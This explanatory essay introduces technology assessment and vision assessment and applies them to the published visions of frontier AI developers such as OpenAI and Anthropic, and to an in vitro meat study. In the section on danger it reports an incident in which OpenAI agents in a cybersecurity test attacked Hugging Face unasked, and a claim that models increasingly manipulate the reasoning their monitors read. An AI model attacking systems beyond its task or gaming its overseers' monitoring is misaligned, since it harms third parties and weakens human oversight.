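# Assessing the guiding visions of frontier AI developers with technology assessment methods

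## What are guiding visions, and what is technology assessment?

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models, and they publish a good deal about the future they are working towards. In its Charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

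This statement is hard to classify. It implies a forecast that AGI will be built, since nobody can benefit from a system that never arrives, though OpenAI adds that the timeline is uncertain. It is also a promise about who will gain. The rest of the Charter contains parts of a plan. OpenAI will try to build AGI itself, expects to need "substantial resources", and would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. The statement has also served almost as an advertisement. When OpenAI created a new legal structure about three years after its founding, *The OpenAI Mission*, by co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, explained the change as a way to pursue the mission, "in particular to raise more capital". Someone who reads the statement only as a forecast will wait to see whether it comes true and miss how people are using it in the meantime.

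Researchers call a statement like this a guiding vision (*Leitbild* in German), meaning a picture of a desired technological future that shapes what people fund, build and regulate now. The researchers who study such visions most closely work in technology assessment, a field that originally studied a different question.

### The question about consequences

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's possible consequences, done to inform public decisions. An early example is the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972. The founding law, which appears in the office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, defines its basic function as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The field's classic question is what will happen if people build and use a technology, including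 the effects that nobody intended.

Early assessment faces a problem known as the "Collingridge dilemma". David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, however, control is "costly and slow", in a phrase of his that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

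Control becomes slow because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, groups with an interest in keeping it form around it and obstruct change. Some technologies become more entrenched than others. Collingridge looked at nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and attributed their inflexibility to long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

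Collingridge thought nobody could reliably predict a technology's harms, so he advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep several options open instead of relying on one. Where they cannot tell in advance what a correction would cost, he advised choosing an option with low fixed costs, so that a wrong decision wastes less. He accepted that this meant forgoing some economies of scale, because it favors many small units over a few large ones.

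*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the Collingridge dilemma is not really a dilemma, and it does look too neat when taken as strict logic. Early ignorance is partial, and Collingridge himself thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they knew the details of a new case. Changing a technology later is costly and slow, but far from impossible. There is still a trade-off between knowledge and freedom of action, which is severe where investment comes early and harm appears late, and mild where neither is true.

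### Why assessors turned to visions

Collingridge's problem presupposes that a technology exists. From the 2000s, however, assessors increasingly had to deal with fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which politicians and scientists discussed at length before there was much to assess. *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why technology assessment changed direction. The other is that governments facing decisions about energy, climate and digitalisation wanted guidance covering very long periods, and the futures being proposed had grown in scale. Expectations about computer-aided design had concerned what the software could do and whether it was useful, while the newer visions described changes to whole societies over generations.

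Forecasting could not fill the gap. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes how the quantitative prediction methods of the 1970s and 1980s lost their standing, partly because efforts to know the future kept exposing how uncertain it was. It recommends a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". Researchers cannot observe the world of 2050, but they can observe what people say about it, who says it, and what they gain by saying it.

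Mehnert and Grunwald (2024), in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, distinguish a "future present", which is a later moment as people will live it, from a "present future", which is an image of that moment circulating today. Hermeneutic technology assessment studies present futures and treats statements about the future as evidence of present knowledge, values and interests. The closely related method of vision assessment also evaluates visions and sometimes helps to reshape them.

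An example from Lösch and colleagues shows the benefit of assessing a vision. Suppose that a ministry adopts a vision of robots caring for the elderly. In a classic assessment, the assessor would ask whether the robots are safe and how they would affect nursing jobs. An assessor of the vision would ask how a shortage of care came to be seen as a problem for robotics, and why nobody in the discussion had proposed reorganising the nursing homes. The assessor doesn't need a forecast to notice that this option is missing.

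Researchers can use this method to learn whose interests a vision serves, but not whether the technology will work, because a self-serving prediction can be correct. Mehnert and Grunwald present their approach as a correction and extension of the older kind of assessment, which seems right. AI needs both kinds of assessment because companies already sell AI systems whose consequences anyone can study, while the visions mostly concern future systems.

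### Visions, imaginaries, expectations and hype

The literature has several terms for pictures of the future, and writers do not always distinguish between them. The terms differ mainly in who holds the picture and how much it covers.

Lösch and colleagues count as guiding visions both society-wide programmes and something as small as the picture of a future product that orients a single development department. At either scale, a guiding vision helps people coordinate and gives them a reason to join in. Some of the most effective guiding visions are unspoken, such as the assumption that traffic will always mean cars.

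A sociotechnical imaginary is a vision that a whole community shares and has built into its institutions, whereas a guiding vision may belong to one team. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the concept by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Both countries had long imagined nuclear power and nationhood together, but in different ways. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state worked into its scientific and political practice. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement that came with them.

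Jasanoff and Kim argue that the imaginaries underlay those responses. The comparison is good evidence that a technology does not determine its politics. It is weaker evidence that the imaginaries caused the responses, because the two countries differed in many other ways. South Korea, for example, had authoritarian governments at the time of both accidents.

Jasanoff later extended the concept beyond nations to corporations, social movements and professional societies. In 2015 she defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025, *Shaping the future*). In this definition, the visions rest on a shared idea of a social order that science and technology can bring about and that in turn supports science and technology.

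The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for a vision that a small group close to a technology puts forward. Unlike an imaginary, a vanguard vision has not yet been adopted by wider society, and it may never be. Hendriks and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Christiansen and Carton of negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air. Technical experts and some policymakers firmly backed the vision for these technologies, but the wider public did not adopt it, and it remained a vanguard vision.

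An expectation is narrower than any of these. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, define expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". An expectation concerns what a technology will be able to do, while a vanguard vision also includes an idea of what sort of world would be good to live in. Industry 4.0, the German programme for digitally connected factories, combined expectations with a broader imaginary about Germany's industrial future. Companies expected smoother processes and new services to sell, and industry associations explained to their members what they needed Industry 4.0 for.

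An expectation becomes hype when people exaggerate it to win attention and resources. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, point out that people use the word both to describe a rise in attention and confidence followed by a fall, and to criticize a reaction as out of proportion. They also stress that people who hype a technology create urgency by telling followers that the chance will pass unless they act now.

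The best-known model of hype is the consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle, a curve that climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into disillusionment and then levels out in productive use. Arie Rip, a scholar of technology dynamics, called it a "folk theory", and Bareis and colleagues agree that it lacks empirical validation. Anyone who believes in the curve can also take each disappointment as a sign that success is next. Exaggeration is better judged against the evidence available when someone made the claim than against the eventual outcome, because even a technology that succeeds may have had promoters who promised far more than they knew.

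### How an expectation can help to fulfil itself

The sociology of expectations studies the effects of such claims. In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, describes technical development as full of anticipations, most of them far less formal than an official forecast. Brown and Michael quote his claim that promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

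The process can begin when a group announces that a technology will soon be possible and important. Investors and ministries who find the claim credible provide money. Scientists and engineers move to where the money and excitement are. Officials write programmes and rules for the technology they now expect. Each decision makes the next more reasonable, because a technology with funds, staff and legal backing is more likely to arrive. Meanwhile, the people who made the promise have to deliver on it. Bareis and colleagues describe how organisations in this position become locked in and find it hard to acknowledge knowledge that does not fit the promise.

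Competition also strengthens a guiding vision's influence. Collingridge noticed that rivals can become so attached to one imagined future that they compete only to reach it faster and stop looking for alternatives.

Nobody in this chain has to believe the vision. Bareis and colleagues report that scientists often reject a vision among themselves but still use it to obtain funding or political support. A company may likewise doubt a forecast but invest anyway because it expects its competitors to invest. So the amount of money behind a vision is poor evidence that its funders believe it.

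A clear example of a self-fulfilling forecast is what Collingridge, in his work on energy, called the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they assume generous growth in demand, and utilities build large power stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast look sound, and the planners repeat the process. Genus and Stirling explain that the circle also makes the alternatives look worse than they are, because expanding the existing system always seems to carry a lower cost of error than investing in efficiency or smaller plants.

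People can create electricity demand by acting on a forecast, but much else that is forecast cannot be created this way. Brown and Michael write that "the past is littered with failed futures", often because materials do not behave as hoped or because publics or professionals are unimpressed. Their own case was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human surgery, which promised a convenient supply of donor organs. The difficulty was that the patient's body may reject tissue from an animal that is too unlike the patient, while a disease may cross between the two if they are alike enough. Investment could pay for research on this problem, but even a large investment could not in itself solve it.

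Failure of this kind is common in young fields. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers formed in 2002 to study the subject, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual results. The damage can also outlast the project. Brown and Michael found that disappointed expectations in clinical biotechnology had severely harmed the reputation of whole professions and institutions, which presumably makes people less likely to believe later promises, even sound ones.

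According to Brown and Michael, people often redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened, and forget the uncertainties on which the outcome once depended. An old promise is therefore difficult to check unless somebody has kept its original wording and date.

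## What futures do the frontier AI developers describe?

AI developers' promises are easier to check than most because company leaders publish them under their own names and with dates. The longest texts are by two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman wrote *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Amodei published a hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, and in 2026 wrote mostly about danger and policy. Leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have described their visions in shorter letters, speeches and interviews.

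The texts contain five kinds of claim: what AI will be able to do, when, what benefits it will bring, what dangers it poses, and who should build it. A single sentence can combine several of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", which is a claim about ability, timing and benefit. A reader might accept that AI could cure these diseases but doubt that it could do so within 10 years.

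### What AI will be able to do

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the most precise description. Amodei imagines a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", can work alone for days or weeks, and can operate a computer and, through it, laboratory equipment. A company could run millions of copies at once, each working much faster than a person. Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

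Altman says less about the system and more about its results. In *The Intelligence Age*, he says that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, can learn the rules underlying any body of data and improves with more data and computing power. He expects it to help people solve increasingly hard problems. His examples, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, are fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics.

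Other developers want different things from AI. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its user well and helps with that person's own goals. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but the developers seldom define it. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, by which he means systems that outperform people in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, and work within set limits. Elon Musk launched xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe.

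In 2026 the discussion turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successor, and the successor is then better at that work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei thought that one generation of AI might build the next by itself in as little as one to two years. By September he was writing that the process had begun across the industry. That month OpenAI said its AI agents were doing about three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

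### When it will arrive

Altman's best-known timing claim is that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", a line that became the headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. If "a few" means two or three, that would be between 2030 and 2032, though Altman added that it might take longer. Nine months later, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputed that essay passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*.

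Amodei said in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His main claim about speed was that about a century of progress would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived, whenever that was. In a 2026 sentence about curing diseases, he instead counted "the next 5–10 years" from the time of writing.

The other developers give vaguer timelines for AGI. Google DeepMind wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* in April 2025 that it could arrive "within the coming years". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would happen within our lifetimes.

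### What good it will bring

Amodei divides the benefits into five areas: biology and health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He is most confident about biology. In his account, AI would do the work of a biologist, designing and directing experiments as well as analysing their data, so it could speed up the whole research process.

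He also explains why a century of progress would take a decade rather than a week. Cell growth and clinical trials take time, some data do not exist yet, and laws and habits slow the use of new treatments. More intelligence can work around some of these limits, but only gradually. His claims about poor countries and democracy are weaker. He thinks AI could help both, but people would have to make a deliberate effort to share the benefits.

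Altman writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that with faster science and higher productivity, "the future can be vastly better than the present" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long had a similar idea. The company's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

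In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg contrasts Meta's vision with that of others in the industry, who he says want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole from its output. He would rather give each person a tool for whatever they care about, including creating things and being a better friend.

### What danger it carries

In 2024 Altman worried mainly about a scarcity of computing power. If it did not become cheap and plentiful, people might fight wars over AI, and AI might become a tool for the rich, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. Unlike most of the dangers in later texts, this one is a reason to build more chips and power plants.

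*The Adolescence of Technology* has the longest list of risks. Amodei discusses AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, individuals who use AI to kill on a mass scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very fast change. His first concern about the seizure of power is China, which he describes as autocratic and second only to the United States in AI. He then writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because they control the datacenters, have the expertise, and interact daily with huge numbers of users.

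In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) stresses the danger that developers do not fully understand what they have made. He describes modern AI as something people grow more than design. One of OpenAI's main safety methods is reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but he concedes that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

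An incident in 2026 supports the worry about control. During a test of their cybersecurity skills, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei accepts that the damage was minimal but worries that a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. He thought this possible within six to twelve months.

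Google DeepMind's 2025 post covers misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), accidents, and harms from interactions among many people and systems. Chinese developers have said less about loss of control. At a conference in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, spoke mainly about employment and warned that AI could take over most jobs within ten to twenty years.

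### Who should build it

Each of these leaders has a reason why their own company should be among the builders. Amodei's is partly geopolitical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The other part is what he calls the race to the top, in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful.

Amodei uses hiring to explain how the race to the top works. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After several recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can apply similar pressure. He admits there is a tension, since the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, but leading also speeds up the field.

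OpenAI gives competition a larger role. In the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Altman had proposed earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, that developers first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

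Liang's reason, as he told 36Kr, is that China should start contributing to the technological frontier after its companies have for years made money from other people's inventions. Suleyman wants Microsoft to build superintelligence to show that it can be kept within limits.

### Where the developers disagree

Frontier AI developers do not agree on what to call their goal or how to define it. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind's 2025 post defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet one definition before the other. Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage, and writes "powerful AI" instead. Altman increasingly writes about superintelligence, and *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!) quotes him calling OpenAI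 "a superintelligence research company". Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, sees AGI as only a stage on the way to superintelligence. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, has dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as meaningless and said he would look for much faster economic growth instead.

The developers differ more sharply on openness. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their main models (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run and adapt the models. Liang described this as a matter of culture that earns respect and attracts talented people. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret. In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer and spread power more widely. But a year later, in the letter on personal superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful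 about what it released.

These visions give the state quite different roles. Amodei wants legislation as well as export controls that keep advanced chips from China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Hassabis has suggested international bodies for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

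Altman's view of the government's role has changed. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. By late 2026 he was again asking for limits, this time through standards shared between developers.

### From 2023 to the calls to slow down

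OpenAI had already raised the idea of slowing down in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), writing that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. A month later, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Musk signed it, but Altman and Amodei did not. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

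The long essays of 2024 and 2025 were more cheerful. Amodei said he wrote his because he thought people needed something inspiring to fight for, and neither the enthusiasts for faster AI nor the advocates of safety had provided it. In January 2026 he complained that public debate had swung from exaggerated doom to talk of opportunity, although "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

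The direct calls to slow down came in September 2026. On the 6th, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Within a week, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI was accelerating AI research and that Hugging Face had been attacked.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Developers now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he believes even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

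His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

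Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The second needs government help because competition law restricts what rivals may agree, and Amodei wants an antitrust waiver (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*, 2026). Musk and Hassabis also backed the call. Altman said the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

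On 30 November both companies went further, in different directions. Amodei's second essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

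OpenAI proposed to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A speed limit like Amodei's would not address this, because a slow developer could still eventually build such a system.

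Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes to stop building AI now. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But both have stated a condition for stopping. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

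## How is a vision assessment carried out?

Vision assessment comes mostly from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, Germany. According to ITAS's *“Vision Assessment” in practice* (2023), people kept asking how non-specialists could carry out such a study, so the institute published a short guide. Schneider (2023), the guide's lead author, stresses that these studies follow no standard scheme and that assessors can vary and combine the tools.

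### From steering technology to studying visions

Researchers in Germany were studying guiding visions by the early 1990s. Some hoped to steer technical development by giving engineers and companies a well-chosen vision to work towards. Andreas Lösch, the sociologist who leads ITAS's research on visions, writes in his 2022 chapter *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken* that there is hardly any evidence of direct success.

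*Vision Assessment*, edited by John Grin and Armin Grunwald in 2000, still expressed the hope of shaping technology through visions. It started from the assumption, stated in ITAS's announcement *Vision Assessment* (1999), that visions guide the development of technology, so anyone who wants to influence that development must first discuss the visions critically. The book's contributors wanted to "critically assess and construct visions", as Decker (2000) put it in *Outline*. The ambition to redesign visions, which later caused arguments, therefore dates from when the method was named.

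In 2007 Grunwald divided vision assessment into three steps. In vision analysis, the assessor studies how people in the media and in research policy give meaning to a technology that does not exist yet. In vision evaluation, the assessor examines the assumptions about knowledge and values behind those meanings. In vision management, the assessor advises politicians and the public so that they can decide without mistaking a vision for a forecast. Early studies dealt mainly with public debates, above all the one about nanotechnology.

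A group at ITAS has developed the method further since 2012. According to *Vision Assessment* (Frey, Dobroc and colleagues, 2022), the group concluded that reading visionary texts was not enough, because a text does not show what people do with it. In 2014 the group began a research project on this and compared cases including robotics, smart grids, laboratory-grown meat and open workshops with 3D printers. The 2023 guide is based on four functions of visions that the group derived from these cases.

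### What a vision does

The four functions are translation, communication, coordination and activation. Lösch describes German experiments with smart grids that show all four. A smart grid uses information technology to control the generation, distribution and use of electricity automatically. Several regions tried out different versions as Germany moved to renewable energy.

Translation connects the present with an imagined future. A vision gives people both a solution and an account of their problem. The smart-grid vision, for example, presented the fluctuating output of renewable energy as a control problem that better technology could solve.

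A vision helps people with different interests communicate by giving them something to discuss. The smart-grid vision was vague enough that electricity suppliers, IT companies and consumers could each interpret it in their own way and then negotiate over what was feasible in their region.

Coordination follows when people begin to act together. Partners in the experiments with different technology, interests and ways of working used the shared idea to fit their contributions together.

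Activation is the pressure that a vision puts on people to take part. The large energy companies saw new markets, IT companies saw a way into the industry, and consumers could become "prosumers", who produce electricity as well as use it. Opponents also feel the pressure because they have to justify their refusal. Lösch notes that these opponents often end up working towards a goal they do not believe in.

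An assessor can use these functions to describe how a vision works, but not to measure how much difference it made. Hausstein and Lösch (2020) say in *Clash of Visions* that by "effectiveness" they do not mean cause and effect. The German government was already pushing the energy transition, which might have brought many of the same partners together without the vision.

### The three phases

Grunwald's steps have become three phases: analysis, evaluation and design. An analysis can be done on its own, but an evaluation requires a prior analysis, and anyone who wants to redesign a vision should complete both first. In each phase, the assessor asks different questions about the four functions.

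| Function | Analysis | Evaluation | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | What problem do supporters describe, and what solution do they propose? | Is their account one-sided, plausible, ethically justified? | What other accounts of the problem and its solution are possible? |
| Communication | Who discusses the vision, who does not, and what can everyone agree on? | Are there good reasons for leaving some people out? Do the powerful dominate? | Who should take part, and how can a moderator make the discussion democratic? |
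| Coordination | Do networks, funding or research projects form around the vision? | Is this cooperation desirable, or does it lock people into a bad path? | What forms of cooperation would a desirable vision need? |
| Activation | How do supporters justify the urgency, and whom do they call on? | Is the pressure to take part justified? Are there alternatives? | How could a vision motivate more responsible research? |

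### Analysis: five things to study

Schneider lists five objects of analysis: discourses, narratives, actors, sociotechnical constellations and sociotechnical processes. The earlier example of a ministry that wants robots to care for the elderly can show what an assessor would do with each.

Discourses are the public conversations about a technology. The assessor asks who speaks, from what position and through which media, and which visions dominate and which stay marginal. For care robots, the assessor would collect policy papers, news reports and films, and interview supporters, critics and researchers.

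Narratives are the stories people tell in those conversations. Assessors ask which problem people expect the technology to solve, which values they attach to it, how long they think it will take, and how their hopes and fears relate to institutions such as the health system. The main technique is to compare the narratives of different groups, because a robot manufacturer and a nurses' union, for example, would probably explain the same shortage of care quite differently.

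The assessor then maps the actors (the people, organisations and companies involved), mostly from documents and interviews. The map records who comments on the vision, whom they address, how much political or economic power each has, and what they do as a result. Schneider also suggests asking what the visionaries' everyday life looks like. Visionaries who have never worked a night shift in a nursing home, for example, may not know which tasks take up the time.

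Sociotechnical constellations are the existing arrangements of technology, institutions and people that a new technology would have to join. The assessor asks how the imagined robot connects to them, whether any device already embodies the vision, and who holds economic power. To find out, the assessor can, for example, observe the work in a nursing home, examine the equipment and ask staff how they see their situation.

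Sociotechnical processes are the changes in those arrangements over time. The assessor looks for forerunners of the technology, earlier debates about it, research funding, investment, political promises and protest, and asks which structures help or hinder the vision. Most of this is historical research and work with documents. Schneider also lists hype-cycle analysis. Because there is little evidence for the hype curve, it is safer to use this method to describe past attention than to predict what comes next.

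### Evaluation: five criteria

Under the first criterion, sustainability, the assessor asks whether what people do because of a vision contributes to sustainable development, and what part sustainability plays in the debate. Possible techniques are scenario workshops, systems analysis and life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. This criterion is the closest to classic technology assessment.

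To assess whether a vision is democratic, the assessor asks whether it matches goals that a society has chosen democratically and whether it allows democratic negotiation. Policy analysis, political theory and the study of power relations can help answer these questions. A vision can pass one test and fail the other, for instance if a government adopts a popular goal but treats one technical route to it as already decided.

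To assess plurality, the assessor examines whether the vision helps people think of several possible futures and whether people from different regions, groups and cultures have a say in interpreting it. One technique is conflict analysis, in which the assessor treats resistance inside an organisation as useful information.

To judge plausibility, the assessor looks for evidence that the goals are achievable and that the necessary technical and social means exist. The assessor also asks whether various actors find the vision plausible, which is a separate question because hype can make a weak claim widely believed. Schneider suggests analysing narratives, arguments and discourses. An assessor can use these techniques to find a missing step in an argument, but needs technical evidence from elsewhere to judge whether a machine can do what its promoters expect.

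The last criterion is connection to the present. Schneider (2023) calls it *Gegenwärtigkeit* in the German edition, roughly "being of the present", and the English edition uses "presence". The assessor asks how a vision relates to present conditions, whether it has broad effects or remains a niche interest, and whether discussing it widens what people consider possible. Schneider recommends literature reviews, expert interviews, workshops and Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

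The guide gives no weights for the criteria and no rule for resolving conflicts between them. For example, a vision of clean electricity from one company's reactors might do well on sustainability but badly on plurality. Two careful assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same analysis, and readers can follow the disagreement only if both explain how much weight they gave each criterion.

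### A vision of meat without slaughter

An ITAS study of in vitro meat shows how analysis and evaluation work in practice. In vitro meat is muscle tissue that researchers grow from an animal's stem cells instead of raising and killing a whole animal. The German research ministry commissioned the two-year study, which began in October 2015, according to Woll and Böhm's *In-vitro-meat* (2018).

The vision of cultured meat came from people developing it or supporting the research. Mark Post's team at Maastricht University had presented the first cultured burger in 2013, which cost about $325,000 to make. The innovators promised that cultured meat would be better for the environment, animals and health, and that people would not have to give up meat.

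*In-vitro-Fleisch*, the project's final brochure by Böhm, Ferrari and Woll, first compared these promises with the evidence. Environmental studies from 2011 to 2015 had varying results because there was no large-scale production to measure. In vitro meat would probably need less land and water than beef, but nobody knew how much energy the production vessels would use, and the advantage over pork and poultry looked smaller. The promise of meat without suffering was not yet realistic, because producers usually grew the cells in serum from calf fetuses, and collecting it was painful for the animals. Nobody had studied the health effects.

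The researchers then held twelve interviews with scientists and with representatives of farming, food companies, environmental and animal-rights organisations, and politics. Members of the public took part through focus groups and a citizens' jury. Some interviewees shared the innovators' vision, but most questioned it and preferred other solutions, which they thought were more realistic.

ITAS's *Project on in vitro meat completed*, however, reports that most interviewees considered in vitro meat an alternative to conventional meat. Both statements can be true if people accepted the product as an option but doubted that it would solve the problems of meat. Critics also worried that a few companies might monopolise production. Everyone agreed that in vitro meat belonged in a broader debate about meat consumption.

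The brochure includes an objection from critical animal studies, which examines the ethics of how people treat animals. The objection is that vegans' discomfort with meat can drive radical change, but in vitro meat might remove that discomfort and keep meat at the centre of people's diets. An assessor who checked only whether the product worked would have missed this objection.

ITAS was less careful when it concluded that most of society wants politicians to promote a rapid reduction in meat consumption. Twelve interviews, some focus groups and a jury cannot establish what most of a society wants. The brochure did allow later readers to check who was right about the technology. It recorded the innovators' dates for their first products, 2018 for one company and 2021 for two others, and the view of a tissue engineer who doubted that anyone would solve the remaining problems soon, or at all.

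### Should assessors judge the content or only the effects?

The in vitro meat team checked the promises and studied how people responded to them. Researchers in the field disagree about how much the checking matters.

The argument for concentrating on a vision's effects came from experience. Frey and colleagues explain that many early visions were too vague and futuristic to test against existing knowledge. These visions still influenced funding and investment, so showing that a promise is unrealistic does not show that it is harmless or unimportant.

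Sand and Schneider (2017) applied this reasoning to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book about AI by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They considered many of its predictions far-fetched and poorly justified, yet eminent philosophers, including John Searle, had responded to it. Sand and Schneider therefore looked beyond the "groundedness of his predictions" and asked how people had used the vision, treating Kurzweil as an advocate of change rather than a forecaster.

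That is a sensible way to study influence, but it leaves a lot out. Their verdict on the predictions dates from 2017, and AI has advanced so much since then that anyone relying on that verdict would have to check the predictions again. A ministry deciding whether to fund a technology still needs to know whether it is likely to work.

Frey and colleagues call a realistic assessment of the promises indispensable, and plausibility is one of five criteria in the 2023 guide. That weight seems about right for a vision whose claims nobody can test yet, but plausibility deserves more weight when people can test them.

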